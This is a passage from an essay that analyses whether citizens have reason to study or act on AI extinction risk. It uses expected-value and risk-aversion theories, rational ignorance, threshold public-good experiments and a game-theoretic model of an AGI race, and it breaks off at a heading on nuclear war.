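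Monton's view is timid because, with his threshold, the dying person accepts about 35,200 trades and then refuses ten times as many years of life because the chance would fall by another 0.1%. A more natural timid view puts a ceiling on total value, so that beyond some point more years or lives add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of a similar limit on how bad things can get, since further years of misery don't seem to become less bad. Kosonen objects that, with a ceiling, saving some large number of people for certain would be better than an almost certain chance of saving a larger number, however large.

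Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. Harris's *Summary* illustrates this view with a choice between two charities. A £1,500 donation to one will very probably save a life by paying for mosquito nets. The other hopes to simulate human brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. The fanatic gives to the second charity if the possible benefit is large enough.

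Wilkinson defends fanaticism by arguing that the alternatives are worse. People who reject it have to turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They also have to treat pairs of gambles with the same structure differently, or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their choices. Their judgments can also depend on distant events they can't affect. If value has a ceiling, how much it matters to save people now depends on how close the total already is to the ceiling, so a citizen might need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding what to do about AI. She may also prefer one option now while knowing that she would prefer the other whatever she learned about Egypt.

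These arguments concern payoffs that can grow without limit, so a citizen needn't settle them before she votes. She could reject fanaticism, put a ceiling on value and still have good reason to spend 20 hours scrutinizing AI developers, as long as she thinks that losing everyone is at least as bad as 2.8 million separate deaths. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares decision theories to a physical theory that fails at extremely high speeds or extremely small masses. Many of them also fail at extremely low probabilities and extremely high values. A presidential vote is a much less extreme case than a charity attempting something physically impossible.

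Another argument for following expected value is that it works out best over a long series of choices. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximize expected value consistently if they thought about the whole series. But a single citizen votes in too few elections to be likely to see the gains. If she votes in 15 presidential elections and has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding each, her chance of ever deciding one is about 1 in 4 million. Kosonen quotes Wilkinson's reply that how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, so it helps if all of them follow expected value. A citizen who cares about everyone can accept that reply, but it gives a selfish citizen no reason to vote.

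### Aversion to risk

Expected value treats a one-point improvement in the chance of survival the same way wherever it comes on the scale. The philosopher Lara Buchak disagrees. In her theory, a rational person may give extra weight to the worse possibilities. With only two outcomes, the value of a gamble is:

value of the worse outcome + r(p) × (value of the better − value of the worse)

Here p is the chance of the better outcome, and the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², she is averse to risk, and a 50% chance of $100 is worth only $25 to her, assuming each extra dollar is equally useful.

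Political action is a long shot, but for such a person it works like insurance if the worse outcome is the catastrophe. Raising the chance of survival from 97% to 98% raises its weight, p², from 0.9409 to 0.9604, so the one-point improvement counts almost twice as much as it does in expected value. A vote's tiny contribution to that improvement also counts almost twice as much.

Doubling the value doesn't help a self-interested voter who stands to gain $0.0002, and neither does more extreme risk aversion. If r is any power of p and the risk is 3%, her benefit can grow by a factor of at most about 12. The call to a state legislator would then be worth less than $6, which is under half what it costs.

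The result reverses for very pessimistic people. With r(p) = p², risk aversion raises the value of a small improvement in the chance of survival only if survival is more likely than not. For someone who shares Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of catastrophe, it lowers that value to about a fiftieth of what it would be without risk aversion. Risk aversion could also make an altruist less keen to prevent extinction if she thinks survival might bring suffering worse than extinction, because she would give extra weight to that possibility.

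A person might instead be averse to the risk of making no difference, and so apply r to the chance that her own vote prevents the catastrophe. With r(p) = p², a 1 in 60 billion chance of saving 340 million Americans is worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent, so she should buy malaria nets instead. This would explain why some altruists dislike politics. But Buchak's theory is about how good the final outcome is, regardless of who brings it about. Someone who aims to keep people alive should be averse to the risk that they die, not to the risk that her own effort makes no difference.

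### Treating extinction as an infinite loss

Some people say that extinction is infinitely bad. If so, even the smallest influence over it seems worth more than 20 hours, and a citizen doesn't need to estimate p. The argument resembles Pascal's Wager, in which eternal life with God is infinitely valuable and any chance of it is enough reason to believe.

Ordinary multiplication doesn't give this result. Some chance of extinction remains whether or not she votes, so both options have an infinite expected loss and neither ranks above the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes several ways to repair the theory. One is to have her always choose the option with the lowest chance of extinction and consider everything else only to break ties.

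With that repair, any influence on the risk is enough to justify scrutiny, but it also justifies any sacrifice. After 20 hours of scrutiny, she would have to do another 20, and keep going as long as each hour lowered the risk at all. A government would have to let a million people die if that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Kosonen retells a story by the philosopher Dylan Balfour about a stranger in a pub who says that a deadly disease is coming. The brewery that makes his favorite ale is also developing a vaccine but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so he asks for a pint. Someone who gives absolute priority to preventing extinction has to buy it, unless she can think of a better way to spend the £2 on preventing it. The stranger warns that she will also have to keep asking which of her actions is least likely to destroy humanity.

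It's also hard to see what would make the loss infinite. One death is a finite loss, and so are eight billion. The online *Summary* of Kosonen's paper puts the number of future people at 140,000 trillion, an enormous but finite number, if humanity could otherwise survive on Earth for another billion years. People who claim that extinction is infinitely bad rarely live as if they believed it.

### What the citizen should do under each theory

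The table applies each approach to the average voter of 2008, who can spend 20 hours finding out which candidate is better on AI. It assumes she will then vote for the better one.

| Approach | A voter who counts only herself | A voter who counts every American equally |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Stays out | Acts |
| Ignoring unlikely outcomes | Stays out | Acts |
| Ignoring her unlikely influence, threshold of 1 in 144,768 | Stays out | Stays out |
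| Ignoring her unlikely influence, threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion | Stays out | Acts |
| Ceiling on value | Stays out | Acts, unless the ceiling is very low |
| Buchak's theory, with r(p) = p² and a 3% risk | Stays out | Acts |
| Aversion to making no difference, with r(p) = p² | Stays out | Stays out |
| Absolute priority for preventing extinction | Acts without limit | Acts without limit |

A citizen who is unsure which approach is right could weight the value each one assigns to scrutiny by her confidence in that approach, as with any other uncertainty. If she counts every American equally, a 1% confidence in expected value is enough to justify the 20 hours, because 1% of $74,000 is $740 and the hours cost $600. But Beckstead and Thomas warn that someone who combines theories this way has to be reckless if she gives recklessness any credence. Any credence in giving absolute priority to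 preventing extinction would dominate her decisions just as easily. People who ignore small probabilities would presumably also want to ignore theories they think are very unlikely to be true, and would then need a threshold for those as well.

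## Learning about the risk compared with acting on it

Twenty hours of study don't guarantee that a citizen will pick the better candidate on AI. Suppose they raise her chance of being right from 60% to 65%, a respectable gain on a subject where experts disagree. In the running example, the average vote in 2008 was worth $74,000 to all Americans if it went to the right side, and did as much harm if it went to the wrong one. The study therefore adds:

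2 × (0.65 − 0.60) × $74,000 = $7,400

Her own share of that is about $0.00002, or two-thousandths of a cent, and the 20 hours cost her $600.

Studying the risk is still worthwhile for an altruist, but it does much less good per hour than voting. An hour spent voting with a 60% chance of being right does about $15,000 of good, while an hour of study does $370. Voting is worth the time for someone who cares about a stranger at least 1/490 as much as about herself, while study is worth it only for someone who cares at least about 1/12 as much.

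| Where she votes | Value to all Americans of voting at 60% (cost $30) | Value to all Americans of the study (cost $600) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest states in 2016 | $880,000 | $440,000 |
| US average in 2008 | $15,000 | $7,400 |
| Safe state (1 in a billion) | $880 | $440 |

In the safe state, even someone who cares about every American as much as herself should vote without studying first. That changes if other people use what she learns. If one friend in the same state follows her advice, the study improves two votes and is worth $880. A selfish citizen would break even only if her study improved about 28 million votes.

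### When information changes a vote

The study has value only because it sometimes changes her vote. It is like an adviser who is right 65% of the time, independently of her prior opinion. Of 100 citizens who start with a 60% chance of being right, 47 will hear advice that contradicts their opinion. If they follow it, 26 move from the wrong side to the right one and 21 move the other way, for a net gain of five correct votes.

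If the adviser is right only 58% of the time, each citizen should trust her own opinion whenever they disagree. The advice is informative, but it has no value because it never changes a vote. To change the vote of someone who is justifiably 90% confident, an adviser would have to be right more than 90% of the time.

*Information Acquisition, Ideology and Turnout* (2006), which covers British voters, similarly concludes that the incentive to learn is greatest for voters who are neither indifferent between the candidates nor strongly ideological. Indifferent voters see little value in voting, and so little value in voting well. Strongly ideological voters expect that news will hardly change their minds. On AI, the voter with the most reason to learn would be someone who thinks the candidates differ on oversight but isn't sure whose policy is safer.

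Some people study politics without any such incentive. Feddersen and Sandroni (2006), in *Ethical Voters and Costly Information Acquisition*, explain this by ethical motives. Others may study politics because they enjoy it. Larcinese, in *Redistribution with Rationally Informed Voters*, compares this enjoyment to that of sports news, but argues that it doesn't fully explain why people follow political news.

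### False beliefs that cost almost nothing

Rational ignorance explains why voters know little, but not why so many are sure they're right. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, noted that political and religious beliefs combine little information with systematic bias and high certainty. He treats irrationality as a good that people consume. A false belief may be comforting or flattering, and people hold more such beliefs when being wrong harms them less, which Caplan calls rational irrationality. In politics, being wrong does the believer almost no harm.

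In the running example, suppose a voter who would have been right 60% of the time adopts a comforting belief that is certain to put her on the wrong side. Her own expected loss is less than three-hundredths of a cent, but the expected loss to all Americans combined is about $89,000.

In Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), Caplan accepts that people generally vote for what they think is best for society rather than for their own material interests, but argues that good intentions lead them to support bad policies when their beliefs are false. But a voter who cared about strangers 1/100 as much as herself would count the $89,000 loss as an $890 loss of her own, and would have good reason to check her beliefs. Caplan's argument therefore applies best to people whose concern for others affects which policies they support but not how carefully they think about them.

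The argument also applies to AI. One person's belief that AI could kill everyone has almost no effect on whether it does, so her belief can depend on how frightening the idea is, whether it suits her politics, and whether her friends would think it clever or crazy. This can make people too afraid as well as too complacent.

Suppose someone owns $50,000 of Nvidia shares, and better oversight would cut their price by 10%. She would lose $5,000, far less than the $130,000 that oversight is worth to her in the running example, so on material grounds she should want it. But her vote has only a 1 in 600 million chance of bringing about either result, so neither sum gives her much reason to think carefully. She gets the comfort of believing that her investments are harmless however the vote turns out, so even a little comfort outweighs both sums once they are multiplied by that chance.

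Employees of AI developers have more influence, but also much more to gain from not worrying. Suppose one employee's work raises the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. If she values her life at $13 million, the added risk to her own life costs her $130, which a selfish person would accept for a good salary. Her work also kills 80,000 people in expectation, so she can treat the risk as zero only if she cares very little about anyone else. Jacob Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic and give up his equity suggests that some employees don't treat it as zero. For the few executives and officials who could raise the risk by one percentage point, the private cost reaches $130,000, which a reckless enough person might still accept in return for a fortune.

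Caplan's critics think he makes voters' mistakes too deliberate. In *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance*, Bennett and Friedman object that he has no evidence for blaming emotion or ideology, and that people who favor harmful economic policies simply don't know better. In his reply, Caplan says they also consider rational ignorance self-contradictory. It is at least puzzling how someone could judge that a fact isn't worth learning without knowing what it is, but she can know from experience that reading about politics is rarely worth the effort. The critics do have a point about people who have never come across the arguments about AI risk, since those people can't have chosen a comforting answer to a question they haven't considered.

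The two explanations suggest different remedies. A clear, free summary of the evidence should help people who are merely uninformed, but it may do little for people who like what they already believe.

### How an ignorant electorate can choose well

*Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli 2003; journal version 2006) showed that a majority can be more reliable than a coin toss even if almost every voter knows very little.

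In his model, voters choose between two policies without knowing which is better for them. Each can buy information that makes her right with probability ½ + x, and greater accuracy costs more. She buys information until a little more would cost as much as it is worth:

pivotal probability × r = C′(x)

Here r is what the right decision is worth to her, and C′(x) is the cost of slightly more accuracy. As the electorate grows, the probability that her vote decides the outcome falls toward zero, and so does x, so individual voters learn almost nothing, as Downs argued.

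But a majority vote adds up many small advantages. With N voters, information gives the better policy a lead proportional to xN, while the random variation in the vote is proportional to √N. If x falls more slowly than 1/√N as N grows, the lead outgrows the variation and the majority becomes almost certain to be right.

Whether this happens depends on how much a very small amount of information costs. In the table's first case, the cost is proportional to the cube of x, the gain in accuracy, so half the gain costs an eighth as much. In the second, it is proportional to the square, so half the gain costs a quarter as much. The results for 100 million voters come from applying Martinelli's formula.

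| Cost of information | Number of voters | Chance that one voter is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube of x | 101 | 58.2% | 95.3% |
| Cube of x | 1,001 | 53.2% | 98.0% |
| Cube of x | 100 million | 50.02% | 99.99% |
| Square of x | 101 | 53.2% | 74.2% |
| Square of x | 1,001 | 51.0% | 74.2% |
| Square of x | 100 million | 50.003% | 74.1% |

If even the first bit of information takes non-negligible effort for the accuracy it adds, voters in a large electorate gather none, and the majority is right only half the time. But if voters receive some accurate information without effort, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the electorate grows. AI news that people hear without looking for it could provide that information.

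The result is fragile in a large electorate. With 100 million voters and the cubic cost, the better policy would receive, on average, only about 18,000 votes more than half. If one misleading story moved 30,000 voters to the wrong side, that side would almost certainly win. Martinelli's voters make their mistakes independently, so the mistakes mostly cancel, but biases of the kind Caplan describes push many people in the same direction and could easily affect millions of votes. Martinelli notes that voters who share sources would face different incentives from those in his model.

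Martinelli's main case assumes that voters start out exactly undecided. Heese finds in *On Political Information and Culture* that if they lean even slightly toward one policy, there is almost always a second equilibrium in which that policy wins whether or not it's better. This can happen with as few as 21 voters. Uninformed people vote for the policy they lean toward, so the result isn't close and nobody has much reason to learn. If more people became informed, the vote would be closer when the initial leaning was wrong, and everyone else would have more reason to learn too.

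For example, if most voters initially believe that AI developers can regulate themselves, they could keep voting for self-regulation even if that belief is false and good information is easy to get. The same is true of an initial belief in strict rules. Heese interprets the two equilibria as different political cultures, one where people expect each other to follow public affairs and one where they don't. This may also explain why campaigns to inform voters have had limited effects, since they make facts easier to get without changing what people expect of others.

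A citizen has little reason to study for 20 hours in either equilibrium. In the good one, the majority is very likely to be right without her, and in the bad one, the margin is usually too wide for her vote to matter.

### Private uses of knowledge about AI

Knowledge can also help people with decisions they make alone. A course page at Pomona College summarizes Caplan's point that the incentives reverse when people decide what to buy and where to work, because their mistakes then harm them directly. Someone can hold a false belief about AI for years with almost no harm to herself as a voter, and then lose a great deal by training for a job that AI takes over.

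If 20 hours of reading raise a citizen's chance of choosing the better of two careers by five percentage points, the reading is worth at least $600 to her if the careers differ by at least $12,000 in lifetime earnings. This is true even if she has no influence on the government. But it gives her a reason to read about what AI can do at work, and she would learn little from that about whether a developer tests its systems properly.

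Learning about disasters can be worthwhile if people can survive them. Suppose a cyberattack carried out with AI might cut off power and card payments for weeks, and a woman without supplies would have a 1% chance of dying as a result. Storing $300 worth of food, water and medicine lowers this to 0.5%. If the chance of such an attack is 5% and her life is valued at $13 million, the supplies are worth $3,250 to her (0.05 × 0.005 × $13 million). If the chance is 0.1%, they are worth $65. The supplies are worth more than their price only in the first case, so knowing the chance of an attack would help her decide whether to buy them.

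Even so, researching the risk may cost her more than preparing for it. If she gives the higher figure a 10% chance of being correct, the supplies are worth about $380 on average, so she should buy them without further study. Knowing for certain which figure is correct would help her only if it is the lower one, by saving her from wasting money on supplies. That knowledge is worth about $210 to her on average, enough to justify seven hours of her time but not 20.

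Her supplies would be useless against extinction whether its probability is 0.1% or 50%, so learning the probability can't improve her preparations. She therefore has less private reason to learn about extinction than about any other outcome, even though she has the most to lose from it.

The risk of extinction could still affect how much she saves. Suppose she has $1 million to spend over two equal halves of her remaining life, and a catastrophe might come between them. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption about how the benefit of extra money declines, she should save 49.7% for the second half if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and 47.4% if it is 10%. Planning for 1% when the truth is 10% is as bad for her as losing about $1,100. Avoiding that loss would justify 20 hours of study if the study could settle which figure is right, but people who have studied the question for years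 still disagree by more than the gap between 1% and 10%.

### Neglect of rare disasters

In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) asked why many people don't insure against large, unlikely losses, even at favorable prices. They argued that finding out the true probability takes time or money. Suppose a homeowner would have to spend $90 worth of time learning about flood risk and insurance, and expects to gain $40 on average from doing so. She does better to ignore the subject, even though a flood could ruin her. This is called rational ignorance, and it doesn't require her to think floods are impossible.

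*Ignoring Disaster*, an earlier draft by Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), also considers people who buy insurance without researching it. This can make sense because the price of insurance is evidence about the risk. If insurers compete and make modest profits, a high premium suggests a high probability of loss. Citizens have no such price to help them estimate the risk of extinction.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably with a specialized insurer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. If the premiums were public, citizens could use them to judge how dangerous each developer is with little effort. They would learn little about the risk of extinction, because insurers don't expect to pay claims after an extinction.

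People can fail to use information about a risk even when they don't have to look for it. The 2001 draft describes an experiment in which people judged the safety of a fictitious chemical plant in New Jersey about the same whether the stated probability was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. In another experiment, many people offered nothing for insurance against a small loss, while others offered much more than the expected loss. Errors about small probabilities can therefore make people too worried as well as too calm.

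In the National Science Foundation's *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997), Kunreuther had earlier said that the price of insurance and the likelihood of disaster matter little in most people's decisions, and that many simply believe disaster won't happen to them. This explanation fits badly with the idea that people carefully compare costs and benefits. If it is right, making information easier to get would help less than the 2004 model implies.

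Stating the same danger in two ways can reveal an error. Kunreuther and Pauly suggest telling homeowners that a flood with a 1% chance each year has a better than 1 in 5 chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe over a century is equivalent to about 0.1% a year if the risk is constant. Someone who would prepare after hearing one figure but not the other is making a mistake, because both describe the same danger.

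Disasters that nobody has experienced are even harder to deal with. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophic risks for different reasons than they overuse shared resources. One reason is the "unavailability heuristic". People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and there are no examples of an AI catastrophe. Flood victims can correct this error after their first flood, but nobody can correct it after extinction. Wiener considers this inability to learn from experience a better argument for precaution than uncertainty is. He also warns that careless precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own.

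Another cause Wiener names is "mass numbing", in which people's concern fails to keep up with the number of potential victims. This is an error for someone who thinks each life matters equally, but a selfish person makes no mistake by feeling the same about a million deaths and eight billion if both include her own. His third cause, underdeterrence, can come from accurate calculation, because a developer has little reason to fear a penalty for a disaster that would bankrupt it or leave nobody to punish it.

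These distinctions affect what information can achieve. Suppose someone gave the citizen a reliable estimate of the risk. If she had been rationally ignorant, she would believe it and might change her savings or buy supplies. If she was making one of the errors above, she might need to hear it in another form before she took it seriously. But a letter to Congress wouldn't be worth a selfish citizen's time even if she understood the risk perfectly.

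## Whether a danger shared by all reduces free riding

Selfish people do contribute to a common defense in one situation. If everyone loses everything unless contributions reach a certain total, a person whose share is needed to reach it must contribute to save herself. If the danger from AI has this structure, the catastrophe objection might succeed even if citizens care only about themselves.

### A game with two stable outcomes

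Economists call a benefit like this a threshold public good. The group gets all of it if contributions reach a certain level and none of it if they fall short.

Suppose ten households live below a failing dam, and each owns a house worth $100,000. The repair will go ahead only if all ten pay $2,000, with no refunds. If nine households pay, the tenth will pay too, because otherwise it loses its house. The same is true of every household, so none wants to back out if it expects the others to pay. But if nobody else is paying, a household that pays loses $2,000 as well as its house. "Everyone pays" and "nobody pays" are both stable, because in either case no household gains by changing only its own decision.

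Each household's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. Paying is worthwhile if the payment has more than a 2% chance of making the difference ($2,000 divided by $100,000). If the nine other households decide independently, each must be at least 65% likely to pay for the chance to be that high. If the repair needed payments from all of a hundred households, each of the other 99 would have to be at least 96% likely to pay.

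Free riding comes back if the repair needs only eight of the ten households:

| Other households that pay | Loss if this one pays | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | $102,000 | $100,000 |
| Exactly 7 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| 8 or 9 | $2,000 | $0 |

Now "everyone pays" isn't stable, since any household could stop paying and keep its house. The stable outcomes are that nobody pays or that exactly eight do, and each of the eight would rather be one of the other two. Even when the danger is shared, paying is in someone's own interest only if she thinks her payment may well be decisive. She is again comparing pB with C, but p now depends on how close the others come to the threshold.

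### Groups of six with a known target

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested this with real money. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated part of the experiment, describes the rules. Each of six players started with €40 and gave €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they hadn't given. If it didn't, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

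An equal share of the target was €20, half of each player's money. The table compares what a player could expect to keep if everyone gave €20 and if nobody gave anything. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

| Chance of losing the money | Kept if all give €20 | Expected if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 (10%) |
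| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 (0%) |

The failures at 10% are weak evidence about free riding, because the target wasn't worth reaching. A single owner of all six players' money would have taken the risk too. At 90%, every player would have been five times better off on average if everyone had paid their share than if nobody had paid, yet half of the groups still failed. A successful group's common fund also paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so some players may have given partly to help the climate.

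### When nobody knows the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, examined what happens when players don't know how much they must contribute to avoid a shared loss. They put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Cheap chips alone could not reach 150, so an equal share was ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, for €6. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but the pledges weren't binding.

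In some groups, a spinning wheel set the size of the loss, the threshold or both after the students had bought their chips.

| What the students didn't know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| Threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
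| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made no significant difference, but cooperation collapsed when students did not know the threshold. Those students proposed higher targets than the others did, yet most of them then bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students buy 135 chips, the tenth can avoid losing €15 by spending €6. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the usual 5 cents, the buyer gains 20 cents on average from an expensive chip, which costs €1. The ten students together gain €2 from it, so each wants someone else to buy it.

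A little uncertainty about the threshold does less harm to cooperation. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation fails once this uncertainty passes a certain level, and their experiments strongly supported the prediction. With the payoffs above, that level would be a range of possible thresholds about 16 chips wide. At that width, each chip lowers the chance of the loss by about six percentage points, just enough to repay the buyer's €1.

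The students weren't entirely selfish. Selfish players who didn't know the threshold would have bought nothing, but more than a third of these students bought exactly ten chips, the most they could buy at the low price. Each of these chips cost the buyer 10 cents and brought the group 50 cents. It seems many people will make a small sacrifice for others but not a large one. This fits the earlier finding that voting takes much less altruism than 20 hours of study.

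### How risk and group size interact

The experiments used groups of six and ten. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, modeled what happens as groups grow. In their model, people meet in groups of N, and at least M members must each give up a fraction c of their money. If fewer do, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses their remaining money. People then tend to copy those who did better.

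Contributing pays better than not contributing when:

r × (chance that exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 members contribute) > c

In one example, a group needs three of its six members to contribute a tenth of their money. If failure means certain ruin, the formula gives a tipping point of 12%. Contributing dies out if fewer people than that contribute at first, and spreads to about 74% of people if more do. If the risk of ruin is 50%, the tipping point rises to 20% and contributing levels off at 63%. If the risk is 25%, contributing dies out however many people contribute at first.

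The danger must be greater to reduce free riding in larger groups. The next table applies the same formula to groups in which half the members must give up a tenth of their money.

| Group size | Lowest risk of ruin at which contributing can last |
|---|---|
| 4 | 23% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 12 | 42% |
| 24 | 61% |
| 48 | 86% |

In groups of more than about 64, even certain ruin is not enough to prevent free riding, because one member is too unlikely to be decisive. Olson had also expected small groups to do better. Santos and Pacheco conclude that many regional climate agreements may work better than one world summit. They acknowledge that their model omits much of what shapes human decisions, including punishment and better information.

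The model's hopeful results come from imitation. People see that groups with enough contributors have kept their money and others haven't, and they change what they do. People could learn this way from regional floods or local AI accidents, but not from extinction.

### What carries over to AI oversight

A low probability of catastrophe hinders AI oversight less than Milinski and colleagues' results suggest. Their players had to give up half their money, which a 10% risk couldn't justify. In the running example, a letter to Congress costs $15, while better oversight is worth $130,000 to the writer, even though that oversight lowers her risk of death by only one percentage point. If ten such people could secure oversight by all writing, each would have a selfish reason to write as long as the chance of the other nine writing was above about 1 in 8,700.

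The size of the group matters much more. Suppose Congress will adopt better oversight if at least 10 million of 20 million concerned citizens write to it, and otherwise won't. A citizen who expects somewhere between 9 and 11 million letters has a 1 in 2 million chance of sending the decisive one, so her letter is worth 6.5 cents to her. To justify the $15, she would have to narrow her estimate to a range of about 8,700 letters that includes the threshold.

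Santos and Pacheco's formula implies that, at these prices, letter writing could last in a larger group, of up to about 48 million people. But the formula relies on the coin-flip model of voting, which would make the number of letters seem far more predictable than it is.

Citizens don't know the threshold either. A bill needs a fixed number of votes in Congress, but no rule sets how many letters will win a legislator's vote. Public pressure probably works gradually, with each letter making action slightly more likely. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, show that how risk declines as contributions rise can strongly affect whether people cooperate. If the risk declines gradually, a citizen is in the same position as Barrett and Dannenberg's students when they didn't know the threshold. Her letter does some good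 however many other people write, but nearly all of the benefit goes to others.

A committee of 12 legislators is in a much better position. Its members know that seven votes are enough, they can talk beforehand, and each can see how the others vote. If they all believe the danger is serious, fear for their own lives could help hold a majority together.

Cooperation was also easier in both experiments than it would be in a national campaign. The students knew how many people were in their group and what everyone had contributed, while nobody notices when one citizen doesn't write. The students also had no reason to doubt the stated odds, whereas AI experts' estimates of the odds of catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more. On the other hand, the students were playing for €40 or less, and people may try harder to save their lives, though higher stakes raise only B, not p.

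Talking about the danger may help in a limited way. In the group experiment reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication helped cooperative players keep cooperating when their group had fallen behind, but it had no effect on genuine free riders.

### A race that shared danger doesn't stop

Tan argues that the danger may not restrain AI developers and governments, even though they have far more influence over it than citizens do. The argument uses a model that first appeared in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region*. Two players (states or companies) race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The first to deploy it wins nearly everything if the system is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

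Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system has a 90% chance of being safe. The prize is worth $1 trillion, deployment costs $0.1 trillion, and a catastrophe would cost each player $20 trillion. If one player is going to deploy now, each would rather it were the one to do so:

| | Deploys first | Lets the rival deploy first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prize | $0.9 trillion | $0 |
| Cost of deployment | −$0.1 trillion | $0 |
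| Expected loss from catastrophe | −$2 trillion | −$2 trillion |
| Total | −$1.2 trillion | −$2 trillion |

A player does $0.8 trillion better by going first, but still expects to lose $1.2 trillion. The loss from catastrophe is the same in both columns, so it cancels out of the comparison whatever its size. Tan calls the range of prizes for which a player races despite an expected loss the "suicide region". With these numbers, the region runs from about $0.11 trillion, above which a player will race, to $2.3 trillion, above which deploying has a positive expected value. Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises the upper limit to about $4.6 trillion and leaves the lower one unchanged.

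A greater danger can even speed up the race when a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, it expects to save another $2 trillion by going first, and a worse catastrophe would increase that saving.

All this depends on the rival deploying if the player doesn't. If the rival would hold back too, the same player should wait, because deploying has an expected loss of $1.2 trillion and waiting has no expected loss. Tan makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can avoid the war altogether, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

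Other researchers reach more hopeful conclusions. According to Tan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that mutual restraint is stable when the cost of an unsafe system exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the paper models the choice before a race begins, while *The Suicide Region* starts with the race under way. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race between states as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. So the households below the dam are a fair model of the race if each side can check what the other is doing. If neither can, Tan's table is a better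 model.

Citizens aren't in this race, since they have no system to deploy and no prize to win. The shared danger partly drops out of a developer's decision, leaving the prize. It partly drops out of a citizen's decision too, because most of the danger is the same whether or not she writes a letter. She is left to weigh the tiny part her letter can affect against the effort of writing it.

Tan's two remedies change what the players stand to gain and lose. The first would require a developer to put down a large deposit before deployment, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from the catastrophe, or $40 trillion in the example, which Tan concedes nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would still make racing less attractive. The second remedy is to share the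 prize, and in the example the loser would need to receive about 49% of it.

Tan also expects that a limited AI disaster would not by itself slow the race, because it would only raise the players' estimate of a loss that cancels out. The disaster could slow the race if it led governments to impose remedies like these.

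## What citizens have done about nuclear, climate and AI risks

If a large enough stake makes people act, those who think a catastrophe is possible should write letters, donate and protest far more than those who don't. If influence is what matters, they should act only where they think they count. Both p and B appear in the formula pB − C, so the two predictions agree about most people. They disagree about someone who expects a catastrophe but thinks she can do nothing to prevent it:

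| | Thinks her action would help | Thinks it would make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a catastrophe | Both predict that she acts | Stake: she acts. Influence: she stays out |
| Expects none | Both predict that she stays out | Both predict that she stays out |

Psychologists use the term "perceived efficacy" for a person's belief about how much difference she, or a group she belongs to, can make. She decides whether to act based on this belief, and she may think her influence is thousands of times greater than it is.

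### Nuclear war

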